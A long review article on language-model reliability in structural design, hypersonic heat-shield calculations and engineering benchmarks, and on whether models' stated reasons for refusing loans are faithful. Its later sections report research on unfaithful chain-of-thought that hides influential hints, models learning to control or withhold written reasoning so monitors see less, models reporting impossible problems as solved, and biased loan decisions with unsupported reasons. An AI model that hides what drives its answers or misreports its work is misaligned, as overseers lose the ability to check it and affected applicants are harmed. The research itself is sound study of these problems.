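In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 13 models 52 standard mechanics problems in autumn 2026, with no software to help. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved all 52. The models still differed on a harder set of 25 problems and in how consistent they were across repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time.

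Whole building frames are harder to describe than single beams. In *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025), the Llama model on its own failed to produce a working program for any of 20 flat frames, with ten attempts at each. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (April 2026) reported accuracy above 90% on every flat frame tested, using several agents that each handled part of the work.

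In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to ten three-dimensional frames. A run counted as correct only if every monitored result was within 1% of a model the team had built by hand. Their system averaged 90% accuracy over ten runs per frame. Its errors included giving a column the properties of a beam and leaving out loads.

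GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the whole input file in one go, never got a frame right. Much of the problem was formatting. The analysis program SAP2000 accepts only exact table names, and it loaded only 4% of GPT-5.4's files and 47% of Gemini's. The multi-agent system had a template of the correct syntax, so the comparison is weak evidence of which models understand structures better. Both general models also made geometric mistakes, such as missing beams and misplaced openings.

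A file that loads and runs can still describe the wrong structure. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 50 standard requests, three times each. When the agents had only general instructions, 87.0% of runs produced a structural model, but only 25.0% produced one that matched the reference structure, so counting every completed model as a success would have badly overestimated this set-up. When the agents could also use instructions and checks written for particular types of structure, the share that matched rose to 84.1%. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the test can't show which changes helped.

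### A design system with three layers of checks

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system for structural design driven by automatic verification, which checks for different errors at different stages. Language-model agents turn a request into a design, while conventional programs do the calculations and most of the checking.

The first layer checks the calculation engine with ten regression tests, which the developers rerun whenever they change the engine to make sure that it still gives the right answers. There are two tests for each of five types of structure: simple beams (supported at both ends), cantilevers (held at one end only), continuous beams over several supports, trusses and frames. In the four tests on simple beams and cantilevers, the engine must come within 1% of the textbook formula. In the other six, it must come within 2% or 3% of a reference result, which mostly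 comes from a model in ANSYS, a separate analysis program and therefore a good independent check. The engine passed all ten tests.

The second layer checks that the agent has built the right structure. Before each analysis, a program confirms that the structural model has at least one node (a point where parts meet), at least one restrained movement, and properly applied loads. The system then draws the structure and shows the user its type, dimensions, supports and loads. It starts the analysis only after the user confirms them.

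The third layer compares the results with limits in design standards. For example, a beam supported at both ends may sag by no more than 1/250 of its span. The check also covers the stress in the material and the slenderness of truss members under compression. For each violation, it lists the actual value, the limit and the excess.

### One beam through the loop

Take a beam that spans 6 m, rests on a support at each end and carries 10 kN per metre. Its ends are free to rotate, which engineers call simply supported. The bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, is greatest in the middle:

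wL²/8 = 10 × 6²/8 = 45 kNm.

The deflection depends on the bending stiffness EI, which combines the stiffness of the material (E) with the shape of the cross-section (I). If EI is 16,000 kNm², the beam sags by

5wL⁴/(384EI) = 5 × 10 × 6⁴/(384 × 16,000) = 0.0105 m, or 10.5 mm.

The limit is 6,000/250 = 24 mm, so the beam passes.

Now suppose that the agent first proposes a slimmer beam, with an EI of 5,800 kNm². The loop would run as follows:

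1. The program finds nodes, supports and loads in the model, and the user approves the drawing.
2. The engine calculates a deflection of 29.1 mm.
3. The standards check reports that this is 21% over the limit.
4. The system adds the violation and the size of the excess to the agent's next prompt. It tells the agent to make the section deeper or use a higher grade of material, and not to make the section smaller.
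5. The agent makes the section 10% deeper. The stiffness of a rectangular section grows with the cube of its depth, so EI rises by a third to about 7,720 kNm². The deflection falls to 21.9 mm, and the beam passes.

The instruction in step 4 follows an example given by Luo and colleagues, but its suggestion to change the grade would not reduce a steel beam's deflection. Higher grades of steel are stronger but no stiffer, so the deflection would stay at 29.1 mm. The next analysis would show this, and the agent would have to try something else. If the design still fails after ten rounds, the system stops with a warning and leaves the decision to the user.

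Once a design passes, the system scores it for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. A low score prompts the agent to propose three alternatives, and the engine analyses each one. The agent is not allowed to shrink the section to save material if the safety score is already low.

### A wrong structure, calculated correctly

Suppose the agent misreads the request and fixes the ends of the beam, so they can't rotate. The maximum moment is then wL²/12, or 30 kNm.

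| | Ends free to rotate | Ends fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum moment | 45 kNm | 30 kNm |
| Deflection if EI is 16,000 kNm² | 10.5 mm | 2.1 mm |
| Deflection if EI is 5,800 kNm² | 29.1 mm | 5.8 mm |
| Upward force at each support | 30 kN | 30 kN |

The engine tests can't catch this error, because 30 kNm is the right answer for a beam with fixed ends. The standards check would also pass the slim beam, because it would use the calculated sag of 5.8 mm instead of the real 29.1 mm, so the repair loop would never start. If an engineer used the 30 kNm to choose the section, the beam would have to resist a moment 50% larger than planned.

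The second layer should catch the error, but its automatic check would not, because it requires only one restrained movement and a beam with fixed ends has several. The user would have to notice from the drawing that the supports are the wrong kind, and someone who has approved many correct drawings may stop looking closely.

A stronger automatic check would compare the supports in the model with those in the request. It should read the requested supports from the user's original words, because the agent's summary may already contain the mistake. A program could also test whether the moment is zero at each end, as it must be if the ends are free to rotate. Comparing the upward forces would not help, since they are 30 kN in both cases.

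To test how models handle impossible requests, Yang and Wang wrote 30 problems in two versions, one valid and one physically impossible, and asked models to mark each as "solved" or "cannot solve". In one impossible version, a gauge showed the end of a beam moving down, although the loads would lift it. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together marked the impossible version as "solved" in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw and answered a corrected problem. A program that read only the status would miss these corrections, which an engineer would see in the full reply.

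Changing the answer format had a large effect. When models could choose "flawed" and had to name the defect, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 in a run at about the same time with the original options. It had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the original options, and Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model had changed or simply varied more than those three runs had suggested. Three of the four models tested with the new format solved fewer of the valid problems.

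### Results with and without feedback

Luo and colleagues ran their system, using DeepSeek V4, on 44 design cases. They ran each case ten times with the feedback loops on and ten times with them off.

| Type of structure | Cases | Met the standards without feedback | Met the standards with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
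| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

Adding agents made no difference by itself. Without feedback, a single prompt, one agent with tools and the full team of agents all scored 56.8%. The repair loop accounted for much of the gain. Removing it on nine of the cases reduced compliance from 100% to 71.1%. All six runs that failed with feedback on involved frames with a faulty basic layout. The loop can resize members but not rearrange them, and in these cases it stopped with a warning.

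The 98.6% compliance figure comes from the same program that told the agent what to fix, so it shows only that the agent can satisfy that program. Scripts also gave default responses in place of a user, so the results don't show how often a real user would spot the wrong supports in a drawing. That check is the only protection against the fixed-end error.

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can decide if a design passes. In the paper's system, an agent proposes changes and a physics engine accepts or rejects the result. When a language model replaced the engine, 58.43% of the designs it accepted broke the rules. With a stronger model, the figure was still 56.94%. Neither model saw the engine's results, so the test shows that a model can't reliably judge a building from its description alone. A model that read the calculated results might do better.

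Jiang and colleagues also applied checks that the agent could not access while designing. With one of the four models they tried, 91.3% of designs met the rules used in the loop. Only 60.8% then passed a simulated earthquake, and 35.6% passed every check, including wind and a rule about the proportions of beams. When the team added the beam rule to the loop, the share of designs that met the loop's rules fell to 61.5%, but the share that passed every check rose to 45.4%. A high pass rate can mean that the checker has too few rules. The extra checks used the same physical model of the building as the loop, so they could all miss an error in that model.

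### What 500 faultless runs would prove

The agent built by Liu and colleagues solved one of the further beams correctly in all 500 runs. By the 3/n rule, this supports a failure rate below about 0.6% (3/500) on that problem. The agent failed once in 500 runs on another beam, which raises the limit to just under 1%. Demonstrating much lower failure rates in this way, such as those required in aviation, would take far too many runs.

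The result applies only to that beam, described in those words, with the same model and prompt. It is weak evidence about other beams. The bare Llama model, for example, became much less reliable when the load was moved onto a support. A tester would learn more about beams in general by running 500 different beams once each than by running one beam 500 times.

The 440 runs with feedback in the three-layer test are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 44 different cases, nine of them frames. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each case got the same score every time without feedback, and scores varied only a little with it. The six failures could all have come from one difficult frame.

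### Why reliability depends on the mix of tasks

Software engineers use the term operational profile for the mix of tasks that a system meets in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply this idea to language models in a method called HIP-LLM. If θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the success rates on different kinds of task, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each kind in the user's work, overall reliability is

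p = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

The table of design results shows why this matters. Frames made up 9 of the 44 cases, or about 20%, and the system met the standards in 98.6% of runs. In an office where frames are 80% of the work, the same success rates would give

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 93.3% = 94.6%.

The failure rate would be almost four times as high, although the system had not changed. The mix also affects how much the feedback appears to help. Compliance would not improve at an office that designs only simply supported beams, but it would rise from 0% to 93.3% at one that designs only frames.

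Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found a similar effect with two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o got 90.9% of one set right and 55.2% of the other. If 10% of a user's questions resemble the harder set, GPT-4o's reliability is about 87%. If 90% do, it is about 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change in the mix would lower its reliability only from about 89% to 85%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on the set where GPT-4o did badly, so something in the set-up may have lowered GPT-4o's score. Both GPT models are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model with uneven abilities.

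HIP-LLM also estimates the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure. If p is known and the tasks are independent, that chance is pⁿ. At 87%, GPT-4o would have about a 26% chance of getting ten questions in a row right, and at 59% the chance would be about 0.5%.

In practice the success rates are uncertain, especially for kinds of task with few tests. HIP-LLM therefore uses results from related tasks to estimate each rate, so tests on Python programs, for example, affect the estimate for other programming work. It also starts from a range of prior beliefs and reports a range of answers.

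A simplified calculation shows how the range works. Suppose an agent has passed 12 of 20 tests on frames, and an engineer had expected a success rate between 80% and 90%, with as much weight as 30 to 100 tests. The lowest estimate comes from counting this expectation as 24 passes in 30 earlier tests, which gives (12 + 24)/(20 + 30) = 72%. The highest comes from counting it as 90 passes in 100, which gives (12 + 90)/(20 + 100) = 85%. Both are well above the agent's 60% score because 20 tests are too few to outweigh the engineer's expectation. With 1,200 passes in 2,000 tests, the range would narrow to between 60% and 61%.

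The method assumes that each task starts afresh and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore exclude agents that carry memory from one task to the next. The method also requires knowing what share of the work each type of task makes up. The team had no records of real use, so they based these shares on the sizes of their test sets. An engineering office could count its past projects, but would have to update the count as its work changed. The weighted sum also treats all failures as equal, so an office would need to account separately for the harm they can do, which is far greater for a mistake in a building's frame than for one in a single beam.

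## Heat-shield calculations: marking the method as well as the answer

A vehicle flying faster than about five times the speed of sound heats the air around it so much that it needs a heat shield, which engineers call a thermal protection system. Before running detailed simulations, they estimate pressure and heating by hand, using formulas that hold only for certain speeds and conditions. A formula used outside its range can still give a believable number. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) therefore marks language models on their method as well as their answer.

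### The tasks and the marking scheme

The benchmark has 420 tasks from one graduate textbook on hypersonic flow. Of these, 170 need a single step, 120 need a chain of intermediate results, 80 combine different areas of physics, and 50 need repeated or coupled calculations. Some require a number, others a derivation or a comparison. The team began with 4,560 passages extracted automatically from the book and removed duplicates, scanning errors and problems with missing data.

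A numerical answer counts as exact if it is within 1% of the reference and as acceptable if it is within 10%. The method gets a separate score out of 100:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Choice of formula | 20 |
| Use of the given data | 15 |
| Consistent units | 15 |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 15 |
| Physically plausible values | 10 |
| Interpretation of the result | 10 |
| Clear presentation | 10 |
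| Stated assumptions | 5 |

Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, marks each answer. It is given the problem, a reference solution, the answer and examples of what deserves each mark. For each criterion it gives 0, 1 or 2 marks, worth none, half or all of that criterion's points.

In a first trial on three solutions, Gemini's marks averaged 92.4 and a human expert's averaged 65.1. The team improved the instructions and examples, then compared Gemini's marks with an expert's on 62 solutions. Agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was highest on the use of the given data and lowest on plausibility, where Gemini was slightly too generous. On seven solutions, one marker gave full marks on a criterion for which the other gave none. Gemini's ranking of six models was almost the same as the expert's, with a correlation of 0.94, which is what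 swapping two adjacent models would produce. Because only one expert's marks were used in the comparison, it doesn't show how much two experts would have differed.

### Acceptable answers from weak methods

Zheng and colleagues sorted the solutions by whether the answer was acceptable and whether the method scored at least 70.

| Model | Acceptable answer, any method | Acceptable answer, weak method | Good method, poor answer |
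|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| GLM-5 | 76.4% | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.7% | 13.8% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.6% | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |

Between 9.5% and 14.3% of solutions reached an acceptable answer by a weak method. Weak methods produced 16% of GPT-5.2's acceptable answers and 40% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

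The cut-off at 70 doesn't separate right methods from wrong ones, although the paper describes these cases as "right answer, wrong reasoning". A solution that loses all 20 points for its formula and none elsewhere scores 80, so it counts as good. A correct calculation with no stated assumptions, no interpretation and a poor layout scores 75. If it also loses half the points for its use of the data, it drops to 67.5 and counts as weak. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how often models used an unsound method.

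The twelve ranked models come in the same order whether they are ranked by method score or by share of exact answers. Cleaning up the questions did change the ranking. GPT-5.1 came fourth on an earlier set of 810 tasks, many of them faulty, and second on the final 420.

The method marks are more useful for finding out what went wrong. The most common error Gemini identified was using the wrong formula, at about 18% of the total, and invented physics or constants made up another 14%. These shares are uncertain because many of Gemini's replies were cut off before they listed any errors. When the team gave GPT-5.2 a calculator, its mark for choosing formulas did not change, but its share of exact answers rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. A sheet of common formulas raised that share only to 54.8%. Arithmetic slips therefore still caused this model to miss a fair number of exact answers.

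### A true conclusion from the wrong theory

One task is to prove that, at very high speeds, certain coefficients stop depending on the Mach number, M, which is the vehicle's speed divided by the speed of sound. One of these is the pressure coefficient, C_p, which expresses the pressure on a surface relative to the speed and density of the oncoming air. Because these coefficients stop changing with Mach number, engineers can apply a coefficient measured at one hypersonic speed to a higher speed.

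A sound proof can start from the shock wave that forms at the front of the vehicle. Behind a shock at an angle β to the flow,

C_p = 4/(γ + 1) × (sin²β − 1/M²),

where γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for ordinary air. As M grows, the term 1/M² shrinks towards zero. With a shock at 30°, C_p is 0.35 at Mach 5 and 0.41 at Mach 20, and it can never exceed 0.42. For a body of fixed shape, the shock angle also settles at a constant value, so M drops out altogether. Claude Opus 4.5 took this route and scored 90, losing marks because it left out a formal step for the lift coefficient. GLM-5 used a related hypersonic argument and scored 100.

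GPT-5.2 used a theory of small disturbances that works only up to about Mach 3. It stretched one coordinate by √(M² − 1), which removed M from the flow equation, and concluded that C_p does not depend on M. Gemini gave it no marks for the formula and 20 overall. As Zheng and colleagues point out, this proof would have passed a check of the conclusion alone.

The derivation is worse than a theory used slightly out of range. Stretching the coordinate also changes the slope of the vehicle's surface, so M returns through the shape of the body. For a thin wedge at an angle θ to the flow, measured in radians, the same theory gives

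C_p = 2θ/√(M² − 1).

This keeps falling towards zero as M rises. GPT-5.2 had therefore "proved" the principle with a theory that contradicts it.

The models' ranking changed on another task, about gas entering the air flow through a porous wall. GPT-5.2 got full marks. Opus 4.5 treated the problem as the design of a fuel injector and scored 20, and GLM-5 derived a law for groundwater seeping through soil and scored zero.

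### Is a correct answer enough?

An engineer who needs one number and can test it may not care how the model got it. The method matters when someone reuses it under different conditions. For a wedge at 2° to the flow at Mach 2, the small-disturbance formula gives a pressure coefficient of 0.0403 and the full shock equations give 0.0421, an acceptable error of about 4%. At Mach 20, the formula gives 0.0035 instead of 0.0052, which is a third too low.

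Someone who tested only the answers at Mach 2 would approve this method, but a reviewer who asked where the formula applies could reject it before anyone used it at Mach 20. Marking the method is therefore most valuable when the method will be used on cases that differ from the test cases. It can't replace checking the answer, because 6% to 12% of solutions in the table had a good method and a poor answer.

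### Does the scheme reward good prose?

Presentation, interpretation and stated assumptions are worth 25 of the 100 points, so a model could raise its score by writing better without calculating better. An experiment by Zheng and colleagues bears on this, although they designed it to improve the models. They told models to follow seven steps that closely match the marking scheme, such as justifying the formula, checking that the result is plausible and explaining what it means.

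Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose by 7.2 points. Its average mark for stating assumptions rose from 0.92 to 1.61 out of 2, but its marks rose only from 1.62 to 1.64 for choosing the formula and from 1.55 to 1.58 for arithmetic. Under the scheme's weights, about four-fifths of the gain came from assumptions, plausibility and interpretation. The calculations hardly improved, although stating assumptions does help reviewers challenge them.

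The objection is therefore a good one against the total score, but much weaker against the separate mark for the formula, where GPT-5.2's fluent proof got zero. A firm using such a scheme could require full marks for the formula and the data, whatever the total. It would still be marking the written method, which may not be how the model reached its answer.

### Testing the design instead

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields, including structures, robotics, control systems and computer chips. A typical task is to design a controller that keeps the temperature of a tank steady. Many designs would work, so there is no single correct answer to compare with. The model submits its design in a fixed format, and a program tests it against the requirements, usually by simulation. The model also writes out its reasoning,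 but this does not affect the score.

The team gave each model three attempts at every task and measured consistency as

R = tasks passed on all three attempts / tasks passed at least once.

If a model passes 40 tasks at least once and 24 of them every time, R is 24/40, or 0.6. OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored 0.62 and 0.61, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.20. Even o1, the most consistent model, failed at least once on more than a third of the tasks it had solved in other attempts.

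R leaves out tasks that a model never passes, so a model that solves only one task, but solves it every time, gets a perfect 1. R also depends on the number of attempts. If a model had an 84% chance of passing on each attempt at every task it can solve, R would be about 0.6 with three attempts and about 0.17 with ten. Three attempts are far too few to measure reliability on a single task. Liu and colleagues used 500 runs for that.

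### How newer models do

EngDesign's original scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best model in 2025, o3, passed 34% of attempts. When the team fed the test results back to it for up to ten rounds, its pass rate rose to almost 60% on a subset of 71 tasks. In February 2026, *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported average scores of 48.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, 51.9 for GPT-5.2 and 53.2 for Gemini 3 Pro on 92 of the tasks. These scores include partial credit, so they are not pass rates. The best comparable average in 2025 was 49.9 on the full set, which suggests that progress was slow.

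The more recent *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) sets 26 tasks, mainly on optical devices such as a chip that separates light of different wavelengths into four channels. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed five. On the 16 open-ended tasks, all of Astra's designs obeyed the manufacturing and operating limits, but only two came within 5% of every performance target. A steady average score can also hide inconsistent work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged almost the same score in three full runs, but its results on several individual tasks varied considerably.

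*SimuVerity* (2026) reports a similar gap between finished work and good work. Six AI systems built models in Simulink, a program for simulating engineering systems. They delivered a model in 84% of attempts, and the model ran in 69%, but it passed the basic engineering check in only 48%.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 50.6%, on the 85 tasks of Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (*PLE*, 2026). It also marked the parts of the exam that needed judgment, so it was partly marking its own work. In the only software set-up that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both used, Opus 5.5 scored 49.3% and Astra 48.3%. A slight bias in the marking could explain that lead.

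All three are harder than a textbook exercise. The best current models solved all 52 standard mechanics problems set by Yang and Wang, and would probably do much better on the heat-shield tasks than GPT-5.2 did.

### How a benchmark can mislead its users

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, list 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone deciding whether to use a model. Their scheme, BenchRisk, calculates the risk from each problem by multiplying its severity by its likelihood, and gives a benchmark points for reducing that risk. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their models to it. The team rates this problem's severity at 0.8 and its initial likelihood at 1. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

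The team scored 26 benchmarks on correctness, consistency, coverage, ease of understanding and longevity, which is how long the results stay informative. Twenty-four scored 28 or less out of 100 on longevity, mostly because their tasks are public. The ratings are expert estimates, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately. Members of the team helped create AILuminate, the benchmark with the highest average score.

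BenchRisk covered neither engineering benchmark, but both have some of the weaknesses it lists. Zheng and colleagues released their tasks and marking instructions, so developers can train a model on the tasks or prompt it to follow the instructions, as the seven-step experiment did. Guo and colleagues published 67 of their tasks with the programs that mark them.

The overall method score is also easy to mistake for the percentage of correct answers. GPT-5.2 scored 87.9, but only 51.9% of its answers were exact and another 29.0% were acceptable. The average also leaves out tasks with no usable answer or no valid mark. On viscous interaction, the effect of the slow layer of air near the surface on the flow outside it, GPT-5.2 averaged just 12 out of 100. The overall score would badly mislead an engineer working on that problem, and even the 12 is a rough estimate because the benchmark has only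 30 tasks on the topic.

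## Refused loans: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Lenders in the United States must give applicants the actual reasons for refusing a loan. If a language model makes or shapes the decision, the lender needs to know what determined the model's answer, and any gap between that and the model's written reasoning has legal consequences.

### What a US lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It can't simply cite its internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score.

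The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal regulator for consumer lending. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons for refusing a loan to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must include every factor that was a principal reason. The number of reasons isn't fixed, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough.

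A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor, so the reasons for a refusal are easy to find. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. A language model doesn't give points in this way. Regulation B treats any system other than a statistically sound scorecard as "judgmental", and the reasons must then relate to what "the person making the decision" reviewed. That wording describes a loan officer better than a model, but the reasons must be the real ones in either case. If an application passes a scorecard and then fails a review by a language model, the reasons must come from the review.

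In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders not to use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing a loan. Circular 2023-03 added that picking the closest item from a sample form is not enough if that item isn't the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Its notice called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the bureau decided not to enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime, as America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports.

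The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which has no exception for complex models. The bureau later removed or narrowed three other protections in the regulation, and two organisations sued over this in October 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). In November 2026, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega still described the duty to give reasons as current law (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

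Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

### Two rights to an explanation in the EU

EU data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak.

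The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It could be enough to explain how far different data would have led to a different result. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the court or data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

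Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person seriously affected by a lender's decision can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Unlike the data-protection right, it doesn't depend on the decision being automated, so it can apply when an employee makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

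Regulation B calls for a short list of factors, while the Luxembourg court's example is an explanation of what would have changed the outcome. A lender can't reliably provide either if it doesn't know which inputs affected the decision.

### Experiments with planted hints

The model's written reasoning is the easiest source of reasons for a refusal, but it is safe to use only if it is faithful. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. Either failure could make a refusal letter inaccurate.

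In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a particular answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer key in the question's data. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the team checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they usually mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

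These rates are out of date, because developers have since replaced both models several times. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 498 questions on 12 newer or similar models with public weights. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs, according to Claude Sonnet 4, which was used as the judge. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

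Young also scored the runs a second way, accepting any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sending the rest to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data included this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
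| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on the scoring method, because reasoning can mention a factor without indicating that it affected the answer. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half of it relied on the professor's opinion. Young didn't have people label the runs, so there is no independent standard for judging which method is more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its rate in 2025. Young attributes the increase to clearer hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

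A model's final answer usually contains less than the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 runs in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's thinking but not in the answer shown to the user. In another 11.8%, it appeared in neither. The questions didn't ask for an account of every influence, so the omissions are unsurprising. But a lender that keeps only the answer loses much of the available evidence about why a loan was refused.

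### Why newer models may be harder to read

A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) examined what makes models better at reasoning without written steps and at controlling what those steps contain. Models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over the written steps. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026), collects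 more evidence for the link with text prediction. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

A more capable model may weigh a loan application without writing down everything it considered. If the model can also control what it writes, a lender that tells it to ignore the applicant's neighbourhood may get reasoning that never mentions the neighbourhood, even if the neighbourhood still affects the decision.

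### What language models do with mortgage applications

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether neighbourhood affects mortgage decisions in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took real applications that US lenders had refused and made two versions of each. One kept the original neighbourhood, where Black, Hispanic or Asian residents made up a large share of the population. The other used the figures for a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same, and only the neighbourhood's relative income and the minority share of its population changed.

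The team gave 8,373 such pairs to four small open models. Three refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the Hispanic versions and 34.0% of the matched White ones. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the minority one. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

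The models had to choose their reasons from the nine standard codes that US lenders report. None of these codes covers neighbourhood, so a model that relied on it could disclose this only as "other". The list also includes credit history and employment history, but the application contained no information about either, so a model that cited one of them would have had no basis for doing so. A fixed list can therefore make an explanation both incomplete and unsound, the danger that Circular 2023-03 addressed.

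These models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much stronger ones are now available, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current systems. A careful lender would also not give a model the share of minority residents. But the experiment detected an effect without asking the models what had influenced them, and a lender can test any model the same way.

Asking the model for its reasons works less well. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared SHAP values, which estimate how much each input moved the result, with models' own accounts of how they classified financial records. Models given no worked examples could not identify an input's effect. In some cases, a model claimed that a higher value would raise its prediction when the effect was strongly negative. Asking for a rationale improved the agreement only moderately.

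### Changing one input at a time

The same approach can test a single refusal. Suppose an applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,250 of it towards debts, and a language model recommends refusal. The lender keeps the model version, instructions and documents fixed. It runs the original application 200 times, then changes one input and runs it another 200 times, and so on. It also counts how often the written reasoning for the original refusals cites each factor. The results, which are invented for illustration, might look like this:

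| Version | Refused | Change | Original refusals citing this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 of 200 (80%) | | |
| Debt payments cut to $1,750 | 60 of 200 (30%) | −50 points | 95% |
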